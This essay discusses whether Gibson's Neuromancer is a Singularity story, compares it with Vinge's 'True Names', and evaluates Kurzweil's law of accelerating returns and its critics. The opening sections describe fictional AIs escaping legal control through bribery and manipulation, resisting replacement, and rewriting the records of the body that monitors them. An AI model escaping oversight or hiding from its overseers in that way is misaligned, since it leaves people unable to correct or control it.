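Although humans cannot predict Wintermute, it is far from infallible and isn't very good at predicting them. It tells Case that it prefers improvising to planning, and it often has to improvise. Armitage's new personality collapses before the job is finished. Molly is captured, and the illusionist Peter Riviera, whom Wintermute chose to get her into the villa, changes sides for the pleasure of it. Riviera says Wintermute has only statistical profiles of people and can't really understand them. Wintermute partly agrees. It can read Case's memories, but it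 says this is different from reading his mind.

The final obstacle is 3Jane, who knows the word and could refuse to say it. Case shouts at her that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but it will at least change something, while her family will only keep rebuilding its walls. She gives him the word. Case has therefore persuaded her to free the machine by arguing that nobody can foresee the result.

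### Why Wintermute wants to merge

Wintermute says plainly that it will cease to exist after the run, because the merger will end it as a separate being. It claims not to know why it is there at all. Case eventually concludes that 3Jane's dead mother, Marie-France Tessier, must have built into Wintermute a compulsion to free itself and unite with Neuromancer. She had rejected frozen sleep as a sham immortality and had something else in mind for the family. If he is right, one of Wintermute's own makers intended from the beginning that it would break the law against self-improvement.

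Neuromancer has no such compulsion. Wintermute makes decisions and acts on the world, while Neuromancer creates personalities and can keep the dead alive inside itself, at least by its own understanding of being alive. It appears to Case as a boy and tries to keep him on a simulated beach with his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee. When that fails, the boy says that he and Wintermute will both die soon, "in one sense".

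Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better replacement. Gibson's two AIs take opposite attitudes to being replaced, and greater intelligence doesn't determine the attitude of either. Neuromancer resists, much as Good feared, whereas Wintermute works for years towards its own replacement because someone made it want to.

### What the merged mind tells Case

Gibson doesn't show the merger. 3Jane sings three notes, and Case drifts through memories of Chiba, the Japanese city where he used to live. He wakes to hear the terminal talking about Swiss bank accounts, passports and changes to the Turing Registry's memory, as the new mind begins by paying the people who worked for it and destroying the evidence.

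It speaks to him once more from the wall screen of a hotel suite, using the face of the Finn, a dealer in stolen goods whom Wintermute often imitated. It says it is no longer Wintermute but the matrix itself, "the sum total of the works, the whole show". Case asks whether this is what 3Jane's mother wanted, and it answers that she couldn't have imagined what it would be like. He asks whether it runs the world now and whether it is God, and it replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things."

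Case asks the mind what it does, and it says that it talks to its own kind. It has found one other, in transmissions that people recorded over eight years in the 1970s. The signals came from the Centauri system, and until now nobody on Earth could recognise or answer them. Light takes more than eight years to make the round trip, so the mind can have done little so far except listen. Case throws a steel star at the screen and tells the mind that he doesn't need it.

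Case's life then goes on much as before. Molly has left him a note and gone. He spends most of his payment on a new pancreas and liver, because the clinic had altered his own so that his usual drugs stopped working. He spends the rest on a new computer and a ticket home, where he finds work and another girlfriend.

One October night, Case sees three tiny figures in the matrix: the boy, Linda Lee and himself. Nearby he hears the laugh of the Flatline, who had asked him to erase his recording when the job was over. So things are a little different after all. A second Case now exists inside the machine, created without the first one's consent.

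The reassurance is also hard to test because the mind has just rewritten the records of the only body responsible for detecting it. Case's ordinary life would look the same whether the mind had no interest in people or was interfering without their noticing. Asimov's Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" also leave daily life undisturbed, which Susan Calvin takes as a sign of how completely they are in charge. Gibson gives no comparable sign that the mind in *Neuromancer* governs anyone, but Case has only its word that it doesn't.

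### "When It Changed"

Gibson returned to this world in *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988). In *Count Zero*, hackers have to deal with beings in the matrix that present themselves as voodoo gods. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, an AI named Continuity describes two kinds of story people tell about the matrix. In one, hidden beings live in it or visit it, and in the other, the matrix itself is something like a god. Continuity says both are versions of "When It Changed" and go back about fifteen years.

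The phrase shows that some characters in the later books believe history has a before and an after, as any story of the Singularity requires. But they know the event only as folklore. Most people still have jobs, bosses and addictions, and many have never heard of it.

The single mind is also gone. *Mona Lisa Overdrive* explains that it broke apart after coming to know the other mind, and that the fragments took the forms of the voodoo gods because these suited them. This is nearly the reverse of an intelligence explosion, since the most capable mind on Earth is soon replaced by several lesser ones.

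### Is it a singularity story?

Terry Carr, who edited the series in which *Neuromancer* appeared, writes in his introduction to the first edition that technological changes seem to be increasing at an exponential rate, and that Gibson shows how strange the future might become if the trend continues. Some details in the novel support him, such as the illegal clinics of Chiba, where new surgical techniques replace the old ones every month.

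Change in the book is fast, but nothing suggests that it is accelerating, or that techniques that used to last for years will soon last only days. Much else in Gibson's future is old or broken. The Flatline kept a second-hand Russian heart until it killed him, and Case flies to Freeside's villa in a tug built around an enormous old air scrubber. Gibson did this on purpose. In *The Art of Fiction No. 211*, a 2011 interview in The Paris Review, he complained that technology in earlier science fiction was so clean as to be almost invisible, whereas he wanted "to see dirt in the corners". Machines that stay in use for decades make a world look believable, but they also slow the kind of change that Carr had in mind.

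During the final run, the word "exponential" occurs to Case when he remembers the story of a king who doubles the number of coins on each square of a chessboard. He is describing what an attack is doing to his senses, not the progress of technology.

The case for an intelligence explosion is stronger at the start of the book than at the end. Besides the Turing law, the evidence includes how the agents found Case. The method used to repair him was so new that the clinic's owner applied for seven basic patents and now controls three major medical research consortiums. Michele thinks this may have been Wintermute's first mistake. An AI still under the legal ceiling has evidently disrupted an entire branch of medicine to pay for one operation. If it had put the same effort into designing AIs, and those AIs had done the same, the outcome might have resembled the process Good described.

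But the book's artificial intelligence makes only one major advance, when Wintermute and Neuromancer merge into something greater than either. The merger triggers no further improvements that readers hear about, and no human or machine designs a successor. Further improvements could have happened without Case, a thief with no interest in computer science, learning of them. That is plausible for the few months after the merger, but less so for the sequels, where the mind has had years to improve itself and has broken apart.

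Neuromancer best fits the version of the singularity hypothesis that concerns the limit on prediction. When Case asks about Wintermute's motives, the Flatline warns him that he can't understand them because Wintermute isn't human. The Flatline adds that he isn't human either but responds like a human. Marie-France could not imagine the mind she helped to create, and Case doesn't try to imagine it.

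Still, Vinge expected forecasts of the world to fail along with forecasts of the mind. In *Neuromancer*, nobody can understand the mind, but the world stays predictable because the mind is looking towards Centauri and leaves human affairs to humans. Anyone who knew Case would have guessed that he would buy drugs and a computer and go back to stealing. If Gibson's picture is coherent, the novel is a useful counterexample to the idea that superhuman intelligence must transform everyday life. But it may not be coherent, because a mind spread through every networked computer in the world depends on people for electricity and repairs, and would have good reason to care whether they kept supplying them.

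*Neuromancer* meets part of the broad definition of the Singularity, because humans permanently lose control of their most powerful machine. But the pace of technological progress doesn't change afterward, so the novel doesn't show progress in general escaping human control. It is a singularity story only if the escape of a single mind is enough. Vinge left it off his 1993 source list, though he almost certainly knew of it, since his own novel *The Peace War* was a finalist for the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, in the year that *Neuromancer* won.

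### "True Names" and other accidental minds

Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981) portrayed a machine mind in a shared network three years before Gibson's novel came out. It follows a group of hackers who meet in what would later be called cyberspace. One of them, known as the Mailman, takes a day or more to compose each reply. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* explains that he began as a program that America's National Security Agency had created about ten years earlier to sit in a computer network and slowly gather data and awareness. The agency cancelled the project but accidentally left a piece of the code running. That code grew, partly by design and partly because the networks around it became more powerful.

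The Mailman's slowness hides the fact that it can't yet hold a conversation at human speed. Wintermute runs much faster than ordinary life. Case spends an hour in one of its simulations while only a couple of seconds pass outside, a ratio of some 1,800 to one. Nobody restrains the Mailman because nobody knows it exists, whereas Wintermute has an owner, a registration number and a police force watching it. Both stories end in a loss of control, through carelessness with the Mailman and through bribery and force with Wintermute.

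"True Names" comes closer than *Neuromancer* to the hypothesis that Vinge later argued for. The Mailman's intelligence rises with the power of the hardware, so the story links the growth of a mind to a trend in computing. The Mailman is also an early example of Vinge's idea that a large network might wake up. The humans grow too, through intelligence amplification. In the final battle, both sides seize computing power from all over the world, causing power cuts and market crashes. In *Neuromancer*, Case is extraordinarily fast in the last minutes of his run, but this is mainly because of self-hatred, and it doesn't last.

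Gibson's idea of two machines that become one also has a precedent. Popular Science describes the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel, in which an American computer in charge of nuclear weapons begins to exchange information with its Soviet counterpart and the two become a single mind within minutes. The dates alone don't establish whether Gibson knew the film or "True Names".

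The magazine complains that all these stories say too little about how the machine becomes conscious. "True Names" explains it in a few paragraphs of the last scene, and in *The Terminator*, released in the same year as *Neuromancer*, viewers learn only that the military system "got smart". The article doesn't discuss Gibson, but his novel partly shares this fault. Wintermute can already think when the book begins, nobody explains how its builders managed it, and Case is barely conscious when the two AIs merge. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, tells the magazine that anyone who has written code knows that a program doesn't work perfectly the first time, let alone turn itself into a god, which is more or less what the merged mind in *Neuromancer* does.

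*Neuromancer* contributes more on the politics of controlling an artificial intelligence than on how a mind could become superhuman. Gibson shows precisely who owns the machine, what the law forbids, how the machine gets money, and why each of its helpers agrees to help. Good and Vinge said little about these questions of control.

### Gibson's own view

Gibson has a reputation for rejecting the Singularity. By October 2011, the article "William Gibson's Geek Rapture and Other Technological Musings" had annoyed Singularity Utopia, a supporter of the Singularity. "Geek Rapture" is a dismissive name, since the Rapture is the moment when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011) replied that the Singularity is about confidence in human abilities, and so is the opposite of a religion.

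A headline and an opponent's complaint are second-hand evidence, however. They show that readers took Gibson for a sceptic, but not how much he rejects. Someone could laugh at the hope of being saved by machines and still think that machines will one day be cleverer than people. *Neuromancer* is compatible with that position, because the superhuman mind in it does not save anyone.

Gibson's account of how he works is another reason not to treat the novel as a theory. He told The Paris Review that he begins with an opening sentence and no plan, and that this method leaves him without much "theoretical or philosophical rationale" for how a story turns out. He distrusts stories that read like homework. He remembered wanting science fiction to have room for antiheroes and less American triumphalism, and he didn't mention superhuman intelligence. Vinge, by contrast, extended the trends first and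 then looked for a plot that would still work.

In the same interview, Gibson recalls watching the word "cyberspace" go from a yellow legal pad to the *Oxford English Dictionary*. By 2011 he thought it sounded slightly ridiculous to speak of cyberspace as somewhere else, because it had turned itself inside out and colonised the ordinary world. In his telling, this large change in how people live had no specific date or sharp break, and people got used to it as it happened.

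Gibson returned to the further future in *The Peripheral* (2014), which is set partly in the 22nd century. He told The Rumpus (2015) that he had forgotten how much extra work it takes to build a future, and that the 22nd century was far harder to write than the book's nearer period. He wanted it to be creepy, banal, very strange and a bit boring, all at once. His difficulty was milder than Vinge's opaque wall, since he said the material began to arrive steadily and on time after a while.

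## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Whereas Gibson had to invent his 22nd century scene by scene, Kurzweil thinks a forecaster can predict much of the future by extrapolating trends. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers can't make them work. To time his own inventions better, he began modeling how electronics, processors and memory were improving.

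These models grew into the law of accelerating returns, the most ambitious argument for accelerating change. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil stated the law in terms of time: as order increases, the interval between important events grows shorter. By order he means how well information fits a purpose, which in biological evolution is survival. Kurzweil (2001) gave the reasoning in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*:

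1. An evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next stage.
2. Its rate of progress therefore increases exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed and value for money.
3. As the process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
4. Any one method, which he calls a paradigm, provides exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then takes over.

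Kurzweil applies the law to life as well as machines. DNA provided a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, and once the Cambrian explosion had settled the body plans of animals, organs such as the brain could evolve faster. Computers are his clearest example of a tool that helps make its successor. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of the next generation's design.

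The second step does not follow from the first. Better tools speed up the work only if the remaining problems don't become harder at the same pace, and this has to be established separately for each technology. Kurzweil relies on data to show that the tools have improved faster than the problems have become harder.

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure is too high because it counts each whole decade at the rate reached only at its end: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 10,240 in the last. A rate that doubles smoothly gives about 15,000. The same doubling also cannot extend very far into the past. Over a thousand years it would multiply the rate by about 10³⁰, so a change that takes a few years today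 would have taken longer than the age of the universe at the rate of the year 1000. Kurzweil estimates that a paradigm shift at that time took a century or two. He avoids the contradiction by adding that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

Still, people do make the mistake Kurzweil describes when they assume that progress will continue at its current rate. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the rest within 15 years. But if their output doubled every year, they would need only a little over 13 years, and the project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

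### When a technology reaches its limit

Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off, so none improves exponentially for ever. He counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, and that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry could be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

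Critics of exponential forecasts usually object that growth stops when a resource runs out, just as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially only until they have eaten the grass. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two practically unlimited resources: the order it has already built up, and the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation but does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

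This explains why a successor might appear, but not why one has to appear in time. Jet engines replaced propellers on long flights, but airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, because nothing affordable has replaced the subsonic jet. Kurzweil says the law covers all technology but can be measured precisely only in information technologies. Aviation suggests that this restriction matters, and that the law may describe an unusual group of technologies whose successors happened to arrive in time.

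### The equations

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. Kurzweil tidied up its notation in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost; W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers; t is time; and c₁, c₂ and so on are positive constants. The model starts from two assumptions:

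- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Dividing both sides by W shows that knowledge grows by the same percentage every year. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, and since V is proportional to W, computing power grows the same way.

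Kurzweil's data seemed to show something faster, so he added N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumed that these also grow exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to both the power of each machine and the resources behind the machines:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W again shows that the percentage growth rate is no longer fixed but rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from time 0 to time t gives the solution:

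W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Here exp[x] means e raised to the power x, so this is a double exponential. The solution printed in the 2001 essay is wrong because it simplifies to the form exp(kt²), in which the growth rate rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages. The appendix corrects the error.

The table shows the factor by which computing power grows in two cases. In the first, resources stay constant and computing power doubles every two years. In the second, resources start at the same level but double every ten years.

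| Years from the start | Constant resources | Growing resources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.3 million |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Both formulas give a finite number for every date, so the law has no singularity in the mathematical sense, as Kurzweil says himself.

The second column depends on the model's assumption that resources for computation grow exponentially without end. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts these resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. If this spending grew faster than the economy for long enough, it would absorb the whole economy and could then grow only as fast as the economy did. Kurzweil expects better computers to make the economy grow faster too. If spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

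Kurzweil also assumes that research gets no harder. In the growth law dA/dt = kAʳ, his first model has r equal to 1, but Cunningham and colleagues report values well below 1 in industries where humans do the research. When r is below 1, exponentially growing resources produce only ordinary exponential growth, because the extra resources go into overcoming the extra difficulty.

Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, because inventions often multiply each other's effects. A circuit that runs twice as fast and an algorithm that needs half as many steps together make a computer four times as fast. Two years before Kurzweil's essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried out this idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that every addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W, and that computers do all the research, so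 that dW/dt = V. Then V = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T.

Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions and found the singularity hard to remove, though a slight change could decide whether the model had one. The singularity disappears when V = W, which is Kurzweil's assumption, but returns when V = W², which would hold if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil considers such formulas in his appendix but rejects them, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential.

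### Computing power per dollar since 1900

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had already traced computing power per dollar back to the mechanical calculators of about 1900, more than half a century before the integrated circuit. This was important to the argument because a trend that is older than the silicon chip may also outlast it.

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the 20th century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. He found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the points is

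log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. The table gives some values of this formula and the doubling times that follow from it.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
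| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains in 2049.

The curve is so steep that errors in estimating the brain's computing capacity hardly change the forecast date. In 2005 Kurzweil halved his estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and the date was still about 2023. His appendix also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ for a simulation that reproduces every neuron in detail, but under his formula this thousandfold increase delays the date by only nine years. The forecast is much more sensitive to the shape of the curve, since all its projections after 2000 depend on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

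### Has the doubling time kept shrinking?

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,000 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when his 2005 book appeared. This is a doubling about every 16 months over roughly 18 years. His own formula predicted a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the gain he reports.

The price of a consumer product supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion calculations a second at ordinary precision, or 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. That is one two-hundredth of what the formula gives for 2023. But Kurzweil's projections assume the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper. In a low-precision mode meant for neural networks, the card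 performs about 660 trillion a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is one twenty-fifth of the forecast for 2023 and matches what the formula gives for 2018.

The forecast was four years late after more than twenty, which is a good result for a technology forecast and far better than a linear extrapolation would have done. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time stopped shrinking and, by Kurzweil's figures, became longer than in the 1990s. The data since 2005 therefore do not support the double exponential, the most distinctive part of his law. They look more like the case in which resources grow quickly but research gets harder.

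The sixth paradigm hasn't arrived on schedule either. In 2026 the leading AI processors are still silicon integrated circuits, though manufacturers now stack some memory chips. Much of the gain in performance came from designs that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once and use shorter numbers. Kurzweil could call this a new paradigm, but if any improvement counts as one, the claim that a new paradigm will always take over is very hard to refute.

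### Modis on exponentials that turn into S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* for a journal. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) called Kurzweil's method "para-science" because it neglects precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of error. His main objection is that natural growth never stays exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes growth with the logistic equation:

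X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

X is the amount of growth so far, M the final ceiling, t₀ the midpoint, and α the steepness of the rise. Long before the midpoint, this S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the exponential that matched it early on is 15% higher than the S-curve, and an observer can begin to tell them apart.

Modis uses this to estimate how much growth is left. Kurzweil had written that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. An exponential has no knee, so Modis interprets the word as the moment when growth begins to seriously affect society. In his examples, this happens between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. Cumulative oil production in the United States, for instance, looked exponential for most of a century. It stood at 7% of its eventual ceiling in the early 1930s,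 by which time cars had replaced nearly all horses. On this reasoning, a technology that has reached its knee can grow by a factor of 14 at most, which is far too little for a Singularity.

Kurzweil replies that paradigms succeed one another, with each new S-curve taking over from the last. Modis counters that a series of small S-curves may itself form part of a larger one, which also levels off. In his model, the small curves become shorter as the large one nears its ceiling, so when new products follow one another three times as quickly as they once did, the technology is about 87% exhausted. The shorter intervals that Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration would then mean that growth is nearly over.

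Modis is right that exponential growth must end, and Kurzweil agrees. They disagree about how high the limit is, which nobody can tell from early data because an exponential curve and an S-curve look so similar at that stage. Modis's own forecasts show how difficult this is. He expected internet use to stop at 72% of the US population, and more than 90% of Americans are now online. He thought the number of transistors on a chip would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Nvidia's H100 processor, announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 25 times as many as the 2012 Intel chip he used to support his S-curve, although the two are different kinds of processor.

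Modis also proposed a test: if the exponential pattern of change continued, the year 2025 would bring more milestones than the entire 20th century. It clearly did not, if a milestone means something as important as modern physics or the discovery of the structure of DNA. But Kurzweil's figures imply a later date. He equates the 20th century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If that rate doubles every decade, a single year will contain as much progress only from about 2043. The test therefore counts against Modis's version of the exponential but can't yet settle whether Kurzweil's is right.

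### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", covers the history of life. Each point marks an important event, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, the invention of writing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened and the vertical axis how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The gap between the origin of life and the first complex cells is two billion years, while that between the personal computer and the World Wide Web is 14 years. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

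The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events, which follows the branch of evolution that leads through mammals and primates to humans. Myers pointed out that a similar series of divisions leads to cows, which would have kept pace with the primates for the first few billion years of the chart, yet nobody would conclude that history was leading up to cows.

Kurzweil had tried to forestall such objections in the book. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Two of the lists are by Modis, one of the law's sternest critics. Modis also grouped the events on the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil presents as further support.

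The fifteen lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil picked his events to produce a straight line, but their compilers all share a bias toward the recent past. People remember recent events in more detail, and recent events leave more records. A museum may list the telephone and the computer separately but treat a hundred million years of bacterial evolution as one entry. More lists of this kind would repeat the bias, so stronger evidence of acceleration has to come from something people can measure without first judging its importance, such as the price of a calculation.

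Kevin Drum, a blogger for the Washington Monthly, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In September 2005, he extended the line to the previous month and found that revolutionary inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, Vinge's interviewer, used Drum's version to make a broader criticism in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the Singularity in 1800, and that someone who drew it when cities first appeared would also have found the Singularity in their own time.

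This happens because the chart's logarithmic axis measures time backwards from today. Suppose that each important event happened half as long ago as the one before: 1,000 years ago, then 500, 250, 125 and so on. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the events form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, and infinitely many of them crowd in before the present. They follow the pattern of 1/(T − t), where T is the date on which someone draws the chart. Kelly attributes the effect to exponential growth, but an exponential never becomes infinite.

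In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that nobody may extend such a line, and called Drum's version "utterly invalid". A forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then must show that new paradigms are available to sustain the growth. He said the milestone chart was meant to show only that evolution and technology have sped up. This is a good answer to Drum, but it makes the chart considerably less important, because a "countdown" that cannot be extended cannot be used to predict a future event.

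Kurzweil also conceded that an exponential curve looks the same at every point and that the Singularity is not a discrete event, but he defended the idea of a turning point with the example of the internet. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers in three years, only a few thousand scientists were interested. When it later grew just as smoothly from 10 million to 80 million, it changed society. The threshold in this example comes from what people do with a network, and his threshold for the Singularity comes from the brain. Neither can be found in the growth curve itself.

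Kelly doubts that anyone would notice such a threshold while crossing it. He imagines cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking. The others have no idea what he means, because only people who already have language can see how great a change it was. When Kelly reposted his essay twenty years later, he still thought the Singularity would always seem about to happen, even after the real change was over.

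### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the law on different grounds in a 2011 article. They argued that fast hardware is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 because scientific progress would have to speed up enormously.

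Allen expected progress to slow down instead, because of what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the brain becomes harder to understand as they learn more. Kurzweil's law starts from the opposite expectation, that each discovery will provide tools for the next.

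In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. Kurzweil had summarised one of those arguments for Kelly in 2006: the design of the brain must be contained in the genome, which comes to between 30 and 100 million bytes once repetitions are compressed. The brain looks about a billion times more complex, but he thinks most of that complexity comes from applying a few rules repeatedly, so scientists would need to understand only the rules.

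The size of the genome is a good reason to think the task is finite, though not necessarily easy. A short computer program can produce results that nobody can predict without running it, and a brain develops from the genome only with the help of living cells and years of experience. Researchers would have to read the genome's instructions and also work out what they do.

Both men focused mainly on the brain, but progress since then has come mostly by the third route on Allen's list. Engineers trained large neural networks on text and built systems that write most of Anthropic's code, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil had predicted in 2001 that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, although he considered copying the brain's design the "most compelling" method. So Allen may have been right about neuroscience but wrong about AI, because slow progress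 in neuroscience does not stop engineers from building AI by other methods.

### Henry Adams and the appeal of inevitability

The American historian Henry Adams is a real counterpart to Kelly's imagined Benjamin Franklin with a chart. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He started from the rate at which coal output doubled and extended the pattern to technology in general, and later to thought. He calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

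Adams made nearly the same argument as Kurzweil, using coal instead of computation, and the date he predicted has passed. His example shows that a persuasive exponential and a confident thinker are not enough to make a prediction correct. It doesn't refute Kurzweil, who had far more data and a theory of what happens when a technology reaches its limit.

Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it is bound to, and regard Kurzweil as the most influential of the second group. Bostrom, who belongs to the first, accepts that superhuman intelligence is likely if present trends continue and such intelligence is technically possible, but says nobody can guarantee either condition in advance. Kurzweil removes the conditions by extending his law from computer chips to the whole history of the universe, and he calls the Singularity a "destiny".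 Fisher and Severini argue that this view is a philosophy of history, not a finding of computer science, so expertise in AI gives nobody special authority on it.

They also warn that the belief has practical effects. A company that considers transformative AI inevitable has a reason to build it before its rivals do. In Kurzweil's equations, its spending is part of N, the resources that keep the growth going. A scientist at IBM had similarly suggested that Moore's law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil disagreed, because the trend began long before the industry had any such goals. His answer works better for the relay machines of the 1940s than for the 2020s, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres partly because they believe in curves like his.

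## Kurzweil's Singularity: the dates, the merger with machines and the forecasting record

Kurzweil used his curves to predict that machines would match human intelligence in 2029 and that the Singularity would occur in 2045. Both dates depend on thresholds he added to the curves.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly and with such deep effects that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". In a Q&A about the book, he defines it more narrowly as beginning when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He bases the date on an estimate of how much computing power the world will produce in a year, rather than on either definition. Human life could be irreversibly transformed while specialists still understood the technology, and the computers could exist without either change.

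### The route to 2029

A machine as intelligent as a person needs enough computing power and the right software. Kurzweil estimates the computing power by looking at parts of the nervous system that engineers have already imitated:

- Moravec calculated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. Each detection takes a computer about 100 instructions, which makes a billion a second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as this layer, so it would need about 10¹⁴.
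- Lloyd Watts's program for locating sounds needs 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain regions that do this work contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole.
- A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ calculations a second for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum. At that rate, 100 billion neurons need 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil raises the figure to 10¹⁶ calculations a second to be cautious. All three examples come from seeing, hearing and the control of movement, and nobody knows whether a gram of brain that does mathematics needs the same amount of computing. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and $1,000 computers to do so by about 2020.

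Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and by 2005 researchers had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought they would have models of all the regions by the mid-2020s and that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a computer. Kurzweil has in mind a panel of experts who ask about love, current events, mathematics, philosophy and the correspondent's own life, so a chatbot that fools a casual user for five minutes would not pass.

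The software half of the argument is weaker. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that Kurzweil says understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but never measures this growth in years or compares it with that of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses data with insight, because scanners may collect twice as much data every year while scientists' understanding grows only steadily. The mid-2020s have passed without detailed models of the whole brain, and AI has advanced without them. If a machine does match people by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but that will be little evidence that his reasoning was right.

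### The arithmetic behind 2045

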